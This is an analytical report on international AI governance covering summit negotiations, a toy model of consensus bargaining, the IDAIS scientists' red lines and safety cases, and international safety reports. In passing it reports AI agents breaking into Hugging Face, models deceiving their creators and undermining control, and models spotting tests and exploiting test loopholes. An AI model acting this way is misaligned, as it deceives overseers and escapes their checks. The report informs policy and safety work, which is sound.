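The harder bargaining took place before the February draft. *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the advisory firm DGA Group, reports that India had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. The February draft already has the new name. DGA Group also notes that the text omits "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, and believes that outside pressure softened some provisions. It doesn't say who applied the pressure or how it knows.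 The United States is an obvious candidate, but the EU also had reservations and reportedly withheld support from some initiatives that it thought duplicated UN work.

India then spent an extra day collecting signatures. Its IT minister had more than 70 and hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said (Arab News, *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*). A host with that aim has little reason to defend a sentence that might keep several countries from signing.

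Negotiators can also weaken a sentence without removing it. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, countries resolved to identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act". The words "as appropriate" let a government sign without having decided to do anything.

### What a host controls

The British government shared its objectives for the Bletchley Park summit on 10 September 2023, more than seven weeks before it began, according to *On the UK Summit*. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Guests could argue about how to describe those risks, but it was too late to change the summit's subject to something else, such as jobs.

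Hosts also decide which countries attend which sessions. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, welcomed China to Bletchley but said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions with like-minded countries, as Fortune (2023) reported. France, by contrast, widened participation in 2026 by bringing Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea into the sherpas' preparations for the G7, according to the Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026). Those countries could comment while the drafts were still changing.

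The UN Global Dialogue gives its host much less power over the agenda. The General Assembly resolution that created the Dialogue listed seven subjects. The Assembly's president appointed two co-chairs, who grouped these into four themes, each tied to particular paragraphs of the resolution, according to the Dialogue's website. Anyone who wanted a different subject discussed in July 2026 would have had to lobby diplomats in the summer of 2025, while the resolution was being negotiated.

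Scheduling can also affect the agenda. The next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027, will take place back-to-back with a forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Countries with small delegations may well send the same person to both, and that person is more likely to work on development than on testing AI models.

### Access or safety?

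The co-chairs' consultation is the best available evidence of what different groups wanted from the Dialogue. Respondents chose up to four of the resolution's subjects to reflect their priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity" (wording reproduced in the OECD's reply, OECD 2026).

IT-Online reports that governments preferred to work on capacity-building, while most other groups preferred safety. This does not necessarily mean that governments are less worried about the risks, because respondents were asked what they wanted to work on. A ministry with no computing power and few engineers might fear dangerous models and still choose capacity-building, because it can start training people next year.

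The preference for safety also does not seem to come only from rich countries. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But the respondents chose to take part, so their answers are a poor guide to public opinion.

The agenda gave both sides a theme, but the results favored the governments' priority. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary names four areas of emerging convergence: the promise of AI for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not include the safety of the most capable models. The co-chairs may have left it out because governments disagreed about it. If so, the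 summary was limited to points of consensus even though nobody had to sign it.

Developing countries have good reason to use the UN for AI governance, because most of them have no part in the main AI initiatives elsewhere. The UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* examined seven of these initiatives and found that only seven countries belonged to all of them. By contrast, 163 countries sent delegations to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

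### Company executives at the table

Companies can reach leaders more directly than through a questionnaire. All 11 people on a partial guest list for the G7 lunch in Évian were company executives, according to CNA's *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety*. The French hosts had invited at least one executive from every G7 country and one from India. That choice alone made the lunch partly about dependence on American suppliers.

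The lunch was closed to the press, but an Axios column republished by Ya Libnan as *New global order* (2026) quotes some of the remarks. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum to set accepted testing standards and analyze risks impartially. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body led by the United States. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the democracies not to splinter. Altman, whom the leaders had just seated beside the American president, also told them not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine".

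It is unclear what the companies gained. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, which resembles Altman's request. But governments had discussed such standards since Bletchley, and the Policy Center for the New South found that the G7 created no new institution. Amodei's invitation to the lunch gave him little power over the US government, which had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its best models five days earlier.

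Companies are also seeking permanent places. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked the UN to let industry participate "on equal footing with governments" and made this part of its definition of success. Tanner and colleagues report that in July the International Telecommunication Union and its partners launched a commission of about 44 members, which includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

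Forums need AI companies' knowledge, since nobody else can describe an unreleased model, but they don't need the companies' help to choose what to discuss. A regulator can question a drug manufacturer about a trial without letting it decide which drugs to discuss, and a forum could treat AI developers the same way.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) that American support for the New Delhi text showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". She may be right, but the American signature is weak evidence, because a government that opposes global rules would sign a text without them whether or not a company had asked it to.

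### Did the attack on Hugging Face change the agenda?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a few days after the UN Dialogue ended. If the attack was a focusing event, later agendas should give more attention to loss of control and incident reporting.

| Forum | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Responsible use of AI in peace and war (September 2025) | Safety of the most capable models (September 2026) |
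| United States and China | Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | A channel for warnings about AI incidents (September 2026) |
| Geneva summit | Goals that did not single out frontier risk (2025) | "Safe use" within one of two priorities (August 2026); government ready to accept a motion on extreme risks (November) |
| APEC leaders | A declaration that names AI (2025) | A text on misuse of "emerging technologies", with nothing on loss of control (November 2026) |
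| All UN members | Co-chairs' summary on development, rights and cooperation (July 2026) | Draft resolution on access, monopolies and the UN's role (November 2026) |

The agenda changed in the first three cases, where only one or two governments had to agree. France chose the Security Council's subject, Switzerland is planning its own summit, and the American and Chinese governments needed only each other's consent. The texts that needed broad support hardly changed.

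Governments' positions changed less than the forums' agendas did. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reports that President Emmanuel Macron had called for stronger international regulation in June, so France already supported it when its foreign minister made the same case in September. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that the American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He said much the same to the Security Council after the attack.

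The subjects were not new either. An OpenAI executive had said that cyber and biological risks from frontier models were among the topics for the Évian lunch, according to Exame's *No encontro do G7, Claude e ChatGPT entram na mesa dos líderes* (2026). The G7 leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents. The attack supplied a real case, which probably helped incident reporting most, because a proposal was ready. Altman had asked for testing standards in June, and in September he also asked for standards on incident reports.

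Other events make the effect hard to isolate. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents over the same summer, and several company heads called for slower development. Experts at Tanner and colleagues' forum on 23 July doubted that the General Assembly would produce much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, though one of them found developers' secrecy more alarming after the attack.

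The American order against Anthropic had a quicker effect on the G7. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order barred foreigners from using the two models, and that the company then suspended them for everyone. Bitter writes that the order brought an existing worry about dependence to the front of the G7's discussions. Macron left the summit expecting progress within weeks on access to American models. The leaders had just seen their own countries lose a service, whereas the victim in July was a single company.

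### A toy example: five states and one text

In this hypothetical example, five states are negotiating a text on testing frontier models. The text's strength can range from 0 (no text) to 10 (no release without foreign inspection). Each state has a ceiling, the strongest text it will accept: 8 for A, 7 for B, 6 for C, 5 for D and 3 for E.

If all five must agree, the text can have a strength of at most 3, because E will block anything higher. The average ceiling is 5.8, but that makes no difference. With ceilings *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the strongest possible consensus text is:

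*S* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

Now F, G and H join, with ceilings of 6, 4 and 2. The text covers eight states instead of five, but its maximum strength falls to 2. If H's ceiling had been 9, the maximum would have stayed at 3. A new member can lower the maximum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

The AI summits are a little different, because a country can attend and decline to sign. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign its declaration, as Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block* notes. A host that accepts some refusals can choose how strong to make the text:

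| Strength of text | States that sign | Strength × signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |

The best text by this crude score has a strength of 5 and leaves out E, G and H. India wanted as many signatures as possible and behaved like a host choosing the top row.

### Small groups or everyone?

The score counts every state equally, so it seems to favour small groups. Suppose H has 75% of the world's AI computing power and E has 15%, roughly the shares the UN panel gives for the United States and China. The text with a strength of 5 then covers at most 10% of that power. Multiplying strength by the percentage covered gives it a score of no more than 50, while the weak text that everyone signs scores 200.

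Which countries a forum needs as members depends on its aim. Preventing loss of control over AI requires the few countries where developers train the most capable models. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons requires almost every country. Sharing test methods requires only willing countries, because five that pool their work benefit even if no others join.

The G7's 2023 code for developers was more specific than anything the UN has adopted, which is an argument for small groups. But a small group produces a stronger text only if it leaves out the most reluctant state. The G7, APEC and the G20 all include the United States, so they currently can't agree on stronger international rules for AI than it will accept. A group without the United States could write a better text, but it would cover few of the leading developers.

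The case for a universal forum rests partly on legitimacy. Bitter points out that the G7's arrangement excludes China, so the G7 cannot claim to speak for everyone. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed that the UN Dialogue work towards a roadmap with a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Such a framework would be valuable, but under consensus it could be no stronger than the least willing member allowed. A vote would avoid that limit but could not compel the outvoted states to follow the framework.

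An important weakness of the toy example is that its ceilings are fixed. Real governments change their minds, sometimes because they have seen others try something without giving up much. This is the best argument for starting small and letting countries join later.

### Voluntary or binding?

A government will usually accept less in a binding text than in a voluntary one, but it may carry out more of what it accepts. Suppose that making a text binding lowers every state's ceiling by 2, and that states carry out all of a binding text but only half of a voluntary one. The original five states would get more from a voluntary text (1.5, half of 3) than from a binding one (1), but if A, B and C met alone, they would get more from a binding text (4) than from a voluntary one (3, half of 6).

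Under these assumptions, a binding text is better only when the voluntary version would have had a strength above 4, so binding rules suit only groups that already want to do a lot. The result depends heavily on how much of a voluntary promise states keep. If they kept only a quarter, the binding text would be better for the original five as well.

Kak fairly described the New Delhi text as "another round of generic voluntary promises", but the United States would not have supported a binding text. Brookings reads the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal international rules. For now, a forum that includes the United States can realistically choose only between vague voluntary promises and precise ones. Precision matters because outsiders can check a promise to publish test results by a certain date, but not a promise to value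 trust.

### Side agreements and middle powers

States can also bargain over several things at once. In the toy example, if A offered E a supply of advanced chips and E raised its ceiling from 3 to 5 in return, the strongest consensus text for the original five would rise to 5. Persuading A, B, C and D to be more ambitious instead would leave it at 3.

The UN consultation suggests a bargain of this kind, because many governments want capacity and most other groups want safety. A testing laboratory in Nairobi would provide both by training local engineers and giving Kenya its own evidence about the models it buys. Richer countries could pay for such laboratories in return for support on common testing standards.

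Side agreements can also have the opposite effect. During the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, and signed a bilateral declaration with the United States that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The next day India published the summit declaration with American support. There is no public evidence that the agreements were exchanged for that support, but a host negotiating a technology partnership has a reason not to press its partner on safety.

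Access to models may become the most valuable thing to bargain with. Many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they can keep using American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues, and Bitter mentions reports of a "trusted partner" programme. The United States could make access conditional on good security and shared incident reports, but it could equally use access to discourage allies from supporting international rules.

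Middle powers, which have some influence but no leading AI industry, are looking for ways to depend less on that decision. In June, Canada announced a plan to help such countries develop an alternative to the large AI companies. At a discussion covered in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe argued that middle powers and countries of the Global South could gain leverage by pooling resources.

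A coalition could, for example, run a joint testing centre and agree that its members' governments will buy only models that pass. That would not need American consent, and a developer that would ignore one government's test might accept a shared one to keep 20 governments as customers. But governments worried about losing access to a model would struggle to threaten not to buy it. Canada's plan would strengthen their position if it produced a good alternative, though the new developer's models would also need testing.

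## What are the expert dialogues, and what have they proposed?

Since October 2023, senior Chinese and Western researchers have met at five International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They can ask for much more than governments negotiating a joint text, who can only go as far as the most reluctant government allows. The researchers meet without instructions, and none of them has to carry out the recommendations. At the early meetings, they proposed rules to keep dangerous abilities out of AI systems altogether. By the fifth, in April 2026, they thought AI systems already had some of those abilities, and most of their proposals were about limiting the damage.

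### How a dialogue works

Four professors convened the first IDAIS meeting and have remained involved since: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation, runs the meetings, usually with a local partner that helps to host. It began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and became independent two years later, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

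A dialogue's funding can discredit its results. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advised organisers to avoid funders with ties to a political party or a known position on the other country. (Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum.) They cite the Pugwash Conferences, at which Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as sympathetic to communism.

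The Safe AI Forum says it takes no funding from corporate AI laboratories. One of its funders is the Packard Foundation, an American charity. The foundation's grants database entry, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Other donors may have given more, but these sums are small compared with the cost of a summit.

Guest and colleagues recommended inviting mainly technical people who would engage constructively, and including some from third countries so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two countries. They also suggested balancing newcomers and regulars. IDAIS has a stable core of seven people who signed all of its first four statements, according to the lists in its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They are the four conveners, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield,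 and the heads of FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum.

Participants speak for themselves, but some have official connections. Karine Perset, who works on AI policy at the OECD, signed the first statement. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists her without her employer. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to be closer to their government than Americans are to theirs, citing the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives money from the central and city governments. Three of the academy's leaders signed the second statement. Such people may have to be careful about what they say, but they can probably reach Chinese officials more easily than an independent academic.

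The talks are confidential so that people can be frank. Guest and colleagues favoured the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. An engineer can then admit that her company's safety filter is easy to defeat without being publicly named. The rule can also keep a good proposal from being rejected because of its author's nationality. But outsiders cannot tell who resisted a recommendation or why. The talks also pose a security risk, because people who discuss how to make powerful systems safe may also explain how to build them. Guest and colleagues therefore advised organisers to set rules against sharing technical details.

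A meeting lasts two to four days. In Venice the scientists spent the first half writing their statement and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Noema, the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the meeting, also published the text in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Beijing the scientists took their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, which does not name them.

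The scientists publish each statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions do not always match. In the English version of the first statement, developers are asked to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system will not cross certain limits. In the Chinese version, they must prove this to obtain the regulator's approval, which is closer to a licensing requirement. At the end of the 2026 statement, the English version puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a translation error that should have been caught before publication.

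### Drawing red lines: Oxford and Beijing

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. The 19 signatories called AI a possible "existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", according to CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that helped organise the meeting. They wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track incidents and have independent auditors examine frontier developers.

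The signatories also wanted red lines that, if crossed, would require a system's operators to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. They did not say where the lines should be, and shutting down every copy would not work for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Five months later, in Beijing, the scientists proposed five lines, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

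- **Replication or improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, by itself, an attack that causes serious financial losses or similar harm.
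- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Deception is on the list because the other four red lines depend on tests, and a model that hides its hacking ability during a test will pass it.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is *able* to do, while the line on power seeking concerns what it does. An ability can be tested before release, so regulators needn't wait for an accident. But an AI agent that can manage a company's servers can probably copy its own files to one of them, so a strict ban on that ability would rule out a lot of useful software. A developer could instead try to keep the agent away from its own files, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the Beijing wording. It is also unclear what "unduly", "substantially" and "serious"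 mean. The signatories recognised that somebody still had to turn the lines into tests, and wanted this done before any system came close to crossing one.

Their most ambitious idea was to enforce a common standard through trade. Each country would regulate its own developers, and international auditors would check that its rules met the standard. Companies from a country that failed would lose access to other countries' markets, which would put more pressure on governments than a voluntary declaration does. However, the plan needs the largest markets to take part, and the American government now opposes international rules of this kind.

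### Venice and the problem of proof

By September 2024 the scientists had drawn red lines but had no way to show that a developer was respecting them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets out the three proposals they made at their third meeting.

The first was *emergency preparedness*. National AI safety authorities would meet in a new international body and agree on a minimum set of measures: registering models, reporting incidents, preparing contingency plans and setting "tripwires" (warning signs that would trigger a response). The Safe AI Forum has continued to work on this. MATS, a research training programme, describes projects there in *Safe AI Forum* on how to classify incidents, investigate them jointly and communicate in a crisis. The United States and China have left most of these questions open in their own incident channel.

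The second proposal, a *safety assurance framework*, would require developers to prove that a system is safe. Suppose a company's new model can find passwords and move files between servers. It has not copied itself, but it has most of the skills needed to do so. Under the Venice plan, regulators would have set an *early-warning threshold* below the red line on replication, and this model would exceed that threshold.

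A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the company would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would need access to the company's staff, systems and records. The government could also require outside experts to approve the case before the company trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

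However, the signatories also believed that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist. If they were right, no developer could write an honest safety case for the most advanced models, and the framework would block their release until that science existed. Supporters would say that aviation and nuclear power work this way, but a developer might reasonably call it a de facto pause.

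*Verification research*, the third proposal, is meant to let outsiders check a company's claim without learning its secrets. If an American company reported that its model had failed to design a pathogen, Chinese officials would want proof, and the company would refuse to hand over the model. The scientists suggested independent audits, software that records what the developer did, and eventually mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for the work through global funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research, a vaguer target than the one third they had asked for at Oxford and in Beijing.

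The Venice scientists asked governments to cooperate on safety separately from their competition over capabilities. That separation is easier to keep for verification than for some other subjects, because a reliable method of checking would help both sides. Dong, of Tsinghua University, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, and argues that scientists from several countries could settle what evidence a developer must provide. But Dong concedes that politics would affect where the red lines go.

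### From forecasts to evidence: Shanghai and London

At the first three meetings, the scientists wrote about loss of control mainly as a future danger. In Shanghai, in July 2025, they said that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They gave examples of models deceiving people, and this was the first IDAIS statement to base its argument on such evidence.

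Two of their three demands, safety assurance and international red lines, came from the earlier meetings, but they now put more stress on red lines that outsiders could verify. The third was research into systems that are "safe by design", so that developers don't have to add safeguards to a finished model. If it worked, this would address deception better than more testing would, because a deceptive model can behave well whenever it recognises a test.

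The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University institute held the London dialogue at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. It was mainly about misuse. The signatories warned that, on current trends, "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected some damage because preparations had started too late, according to the full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They were concerned about attacks on hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets and air traffic control.

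They reasoned that frontier models could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, so a person using one would not need the skills that an intelligence agency spends years developing. The forecast may prove right, but it will be hard to judge in April 2027 because the signatories did not say which capabilities they meant or how little skill counts as "minimal". The attack on Hugging Face three months later showed what AI agents could do without an attacker's instructions, but it does not settle whether the forecast is right, because the agents belonged to one of the world's richest AI companies.

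The scientists were more cautious about biology. They wrote that in two years AI systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them on written questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. As of mid-2025, the systems could help non-experts with some steps of actual laboratory work. A person who can get a correct protocol from a chatbot may still fail to carry it out, so the written results probably overstate the present danger.

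The proposals are much more detailed than those of 2023. For cyberattacks, the scientists wanted:

- capability thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release, with legal force;
- early access for verified defenders, so that they can repair flaws before others can exploit them;
- identity checks for users of the most capable models;
- a system for sharing signs of misuse between countries;
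- public money to replace old, insecure software.

For biology, they asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and related materials, and for developers of open models to remove dangerous material from the training data. They also proposed graded oversight, similar to the safety levels of biological laboratories. They named the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate.

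The scientists were now asking for less than they had in Beijing. In 2024 they wanted no AI system to be able to mount a serious cyberattack on its own. Two years later they were asking who should get access to systems with advanced attack capabilities, and how much time defenders should have first. The change is sensible if the abilities already exist, and the new demands are probably easier for governments to meet, because few governments want criminals to be able to shut down a hospital, whatever they think about machines escaping human control.

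### Other rooms

Most of the other channels involve some of the same people. They differ in how public they are and in whether officials and companies help write the result.

| Channel | Who meets whom | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| US–China think-tank talks | American and Chinese security and technology specialists, including former officials | Private discussion, with occasional joint papers |
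| Forums at the World AI Conference, Shanghai | Chinese and foreign scientists, companies and officials | Public speeches and published proposals |
| International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, Singapore | Researchers, frontier developers and government safety institutes | The Singapore Consensus on research priorities |

The Brookings Institution and a security centre at Tsinghua University began private talks on AI and national security in 2019, well before most governments took an interest in frontier models. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, helped start the talks and later signed three of the IDAIS statements. Private talks suit military subjects because a published statement might embarrass both sides, but outsiders have little basis for judging such talks.

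Much more happens in public in Shanghai. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety group, holds forums around the city's yearly World AI Conference. In 2025 the conference also had its first plenary on AI safety, hosted by the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) recounts how several prominent Chinese experts built the association. Concordia AI reported that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves. Concordia AI also takes ideas from one meeting to another. Two months after the Beijing dialogue, it cited the five red lines at the Seoul summit.

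Singapore's government began its own exchange in April 2025 and held a second in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the latest result, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from Britain, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea. Employees of rival American and Chinese companies could agree because the subject was research. Nobody had to accept a limit on a product, and a better way to test a model helps every company that uses it.

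The contributors divide the research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, keeping control of them after release, and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

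Two findings from Casper and Mindermann bear on the London proposals. They report that openly downloadable models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so identity checks on a closed model may give defenders less than a year before anyone can download something similar. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that the main problem is a lack of incentive to use them. The Singapore Consensus can do little about that because its contributors set out to agree on research and left policy to others.

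The broad agreement between Singapore and IDAIS is weaker confirmation than it looks, because at least eight of the 14 members of Singapore's steering committee, including all four IDAIS conveners, had signed an IDAIS statement.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 campaigners took the idea of red lines from closed meetings to the public. As world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 people and 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The French AI safety centre CeSIA, The Future Society and CHAI led the campaign, according to The Verge Today's *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations*, and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa mentioned it in a speech at the Assembly.

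The signatories were more varied than the IDAIS scientists. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. The campaign's list, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, also includes a member of the European Parliament, a former UN assistant secretary-general and a bank's head of cybersecurity research.

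Defining red lines is harder than signing a call for them, and one of the call's organisers later held an expert workshop to do so. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers subjects well beyond the Beijing list, including the manipulation of children, autonomous weapons and human rights. A longer list attracts more campaigners but also gives governments more to reject. The report's specific red lines had notable support among the workshop participants, but not full consensus.

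In early December 2026, with less than a month left, there was no sign that governments would meet the deadline. Neither the New Delhi declaration nor the Shenzhen Outlook sets any red lines. The closest thing is still the 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons, which covers only two countries and one use of AI. Setting a date at least makes failure easy to see, and the campaigners can make the same request in Geneva in 2027.

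### Who is missing

No one from an institution in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. Although the most dangerous models come from the United States and China, as the organisers might point out, the scientists also proposed making access to world markets depend on a common standard, which would affect countries that had no part in writing it. Singapore's exchange is somewhat more inclusive, with contributors from India and the Gulf.

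Some of the people who would have to act are also absent. Employees of Anthropic and of the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun signed at least one of the four statements, but nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The organisers describe meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but none with serving American officials. This may be because of where the meetings took place, and a dialogue held in the United States could correct it.

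Most signatories are computer scientists, and a few are specialists in law or international relations. The first four lists show no one with a post in biology or medicine, although the scientists had been warning about biological weapons since 2023. Trade unions and the groups that complained before Bletchley about harm to workers are also missing. The contributors at Singapore covered child safety and mental health, so a technical meeting can address present harms without abandoning extreme ones.

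The invitations also favour one view of the danger. Guest and colleagues advised choosing people who are keen to work together on AI safety, which makes meetings productive but also makes participants more likely to agree before they arrive. Yann LeCun, who briefed the Security Council in 2024, has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity, and he did not sign any of the first four statements. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton, so a minister who hears that the field's leading scientists agree about the danger should know that LeCun does not.

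## What do the international scientific reports contribute?

The organisers of an expert dialogue choose the participants, so a minister can dismiss the result as the opinion of a few like-minded scientists. Governments have also commissioned two assessments with wider participation: the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley asked for, and the reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. These give rival countries a common account of what the most capable models can do. Because the scientists let governments decide how to respond, governments can accept the reports more readily, but they can also ignore them more easily.

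### The report that began at Bletchley

IISD notes that the British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, run the secretariat.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition, most of them from universities and research groups. According to Bengio and colleagues, they sent their draft to an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities.

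The advisory panel gives only technical feedback. If China's nominee thinks the section on cyberattacks exaggerates a danger, the writers have to consider the comment, but they decide whether to change the text. They treat comments from companies the same way. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products the report assesses.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record disagreement by subject, without naming the people who disagree. They note, for example, that some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. Readers cannot tell whether a particular country's nominee, such as Kenya's, objected to that section. For the pace of progress up to 2030, the report uses four OECD scenarios, which range from stagnation to acceleration. According to a disclaimer, the text does not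 necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair.

### What the February 2026 edition concludes

Bengio and colleagues found well-documented cases of AI being misused for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common such misuse is. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether this ability would help attackers or defenders more.

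Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon. This precaution does not show that a novice would succeed. An attacker would still need materials, and the report says it is hard to judge how much of a barrier that remains.

On malfunctions, the report concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for a full loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. More worryingly, it found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

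The third category, systemic risks, covers jobs and human autonomy. Early studies suggested that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. AI companion apps had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed signs of growing loneliness.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 used evidence published before December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. The report estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that by April 2026, Mozilla was fixing 423 security bugs a month in Firefox with the help of advanced models, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

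### How the UN chose its 40 experts

Candidates from over 140 countries answered an open call for the panel in the autumn of 2025. The secretary-general considered expertise, discipline, region, gender and governments' nominations when selecting members, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Members serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality. The United States and China have two members each.

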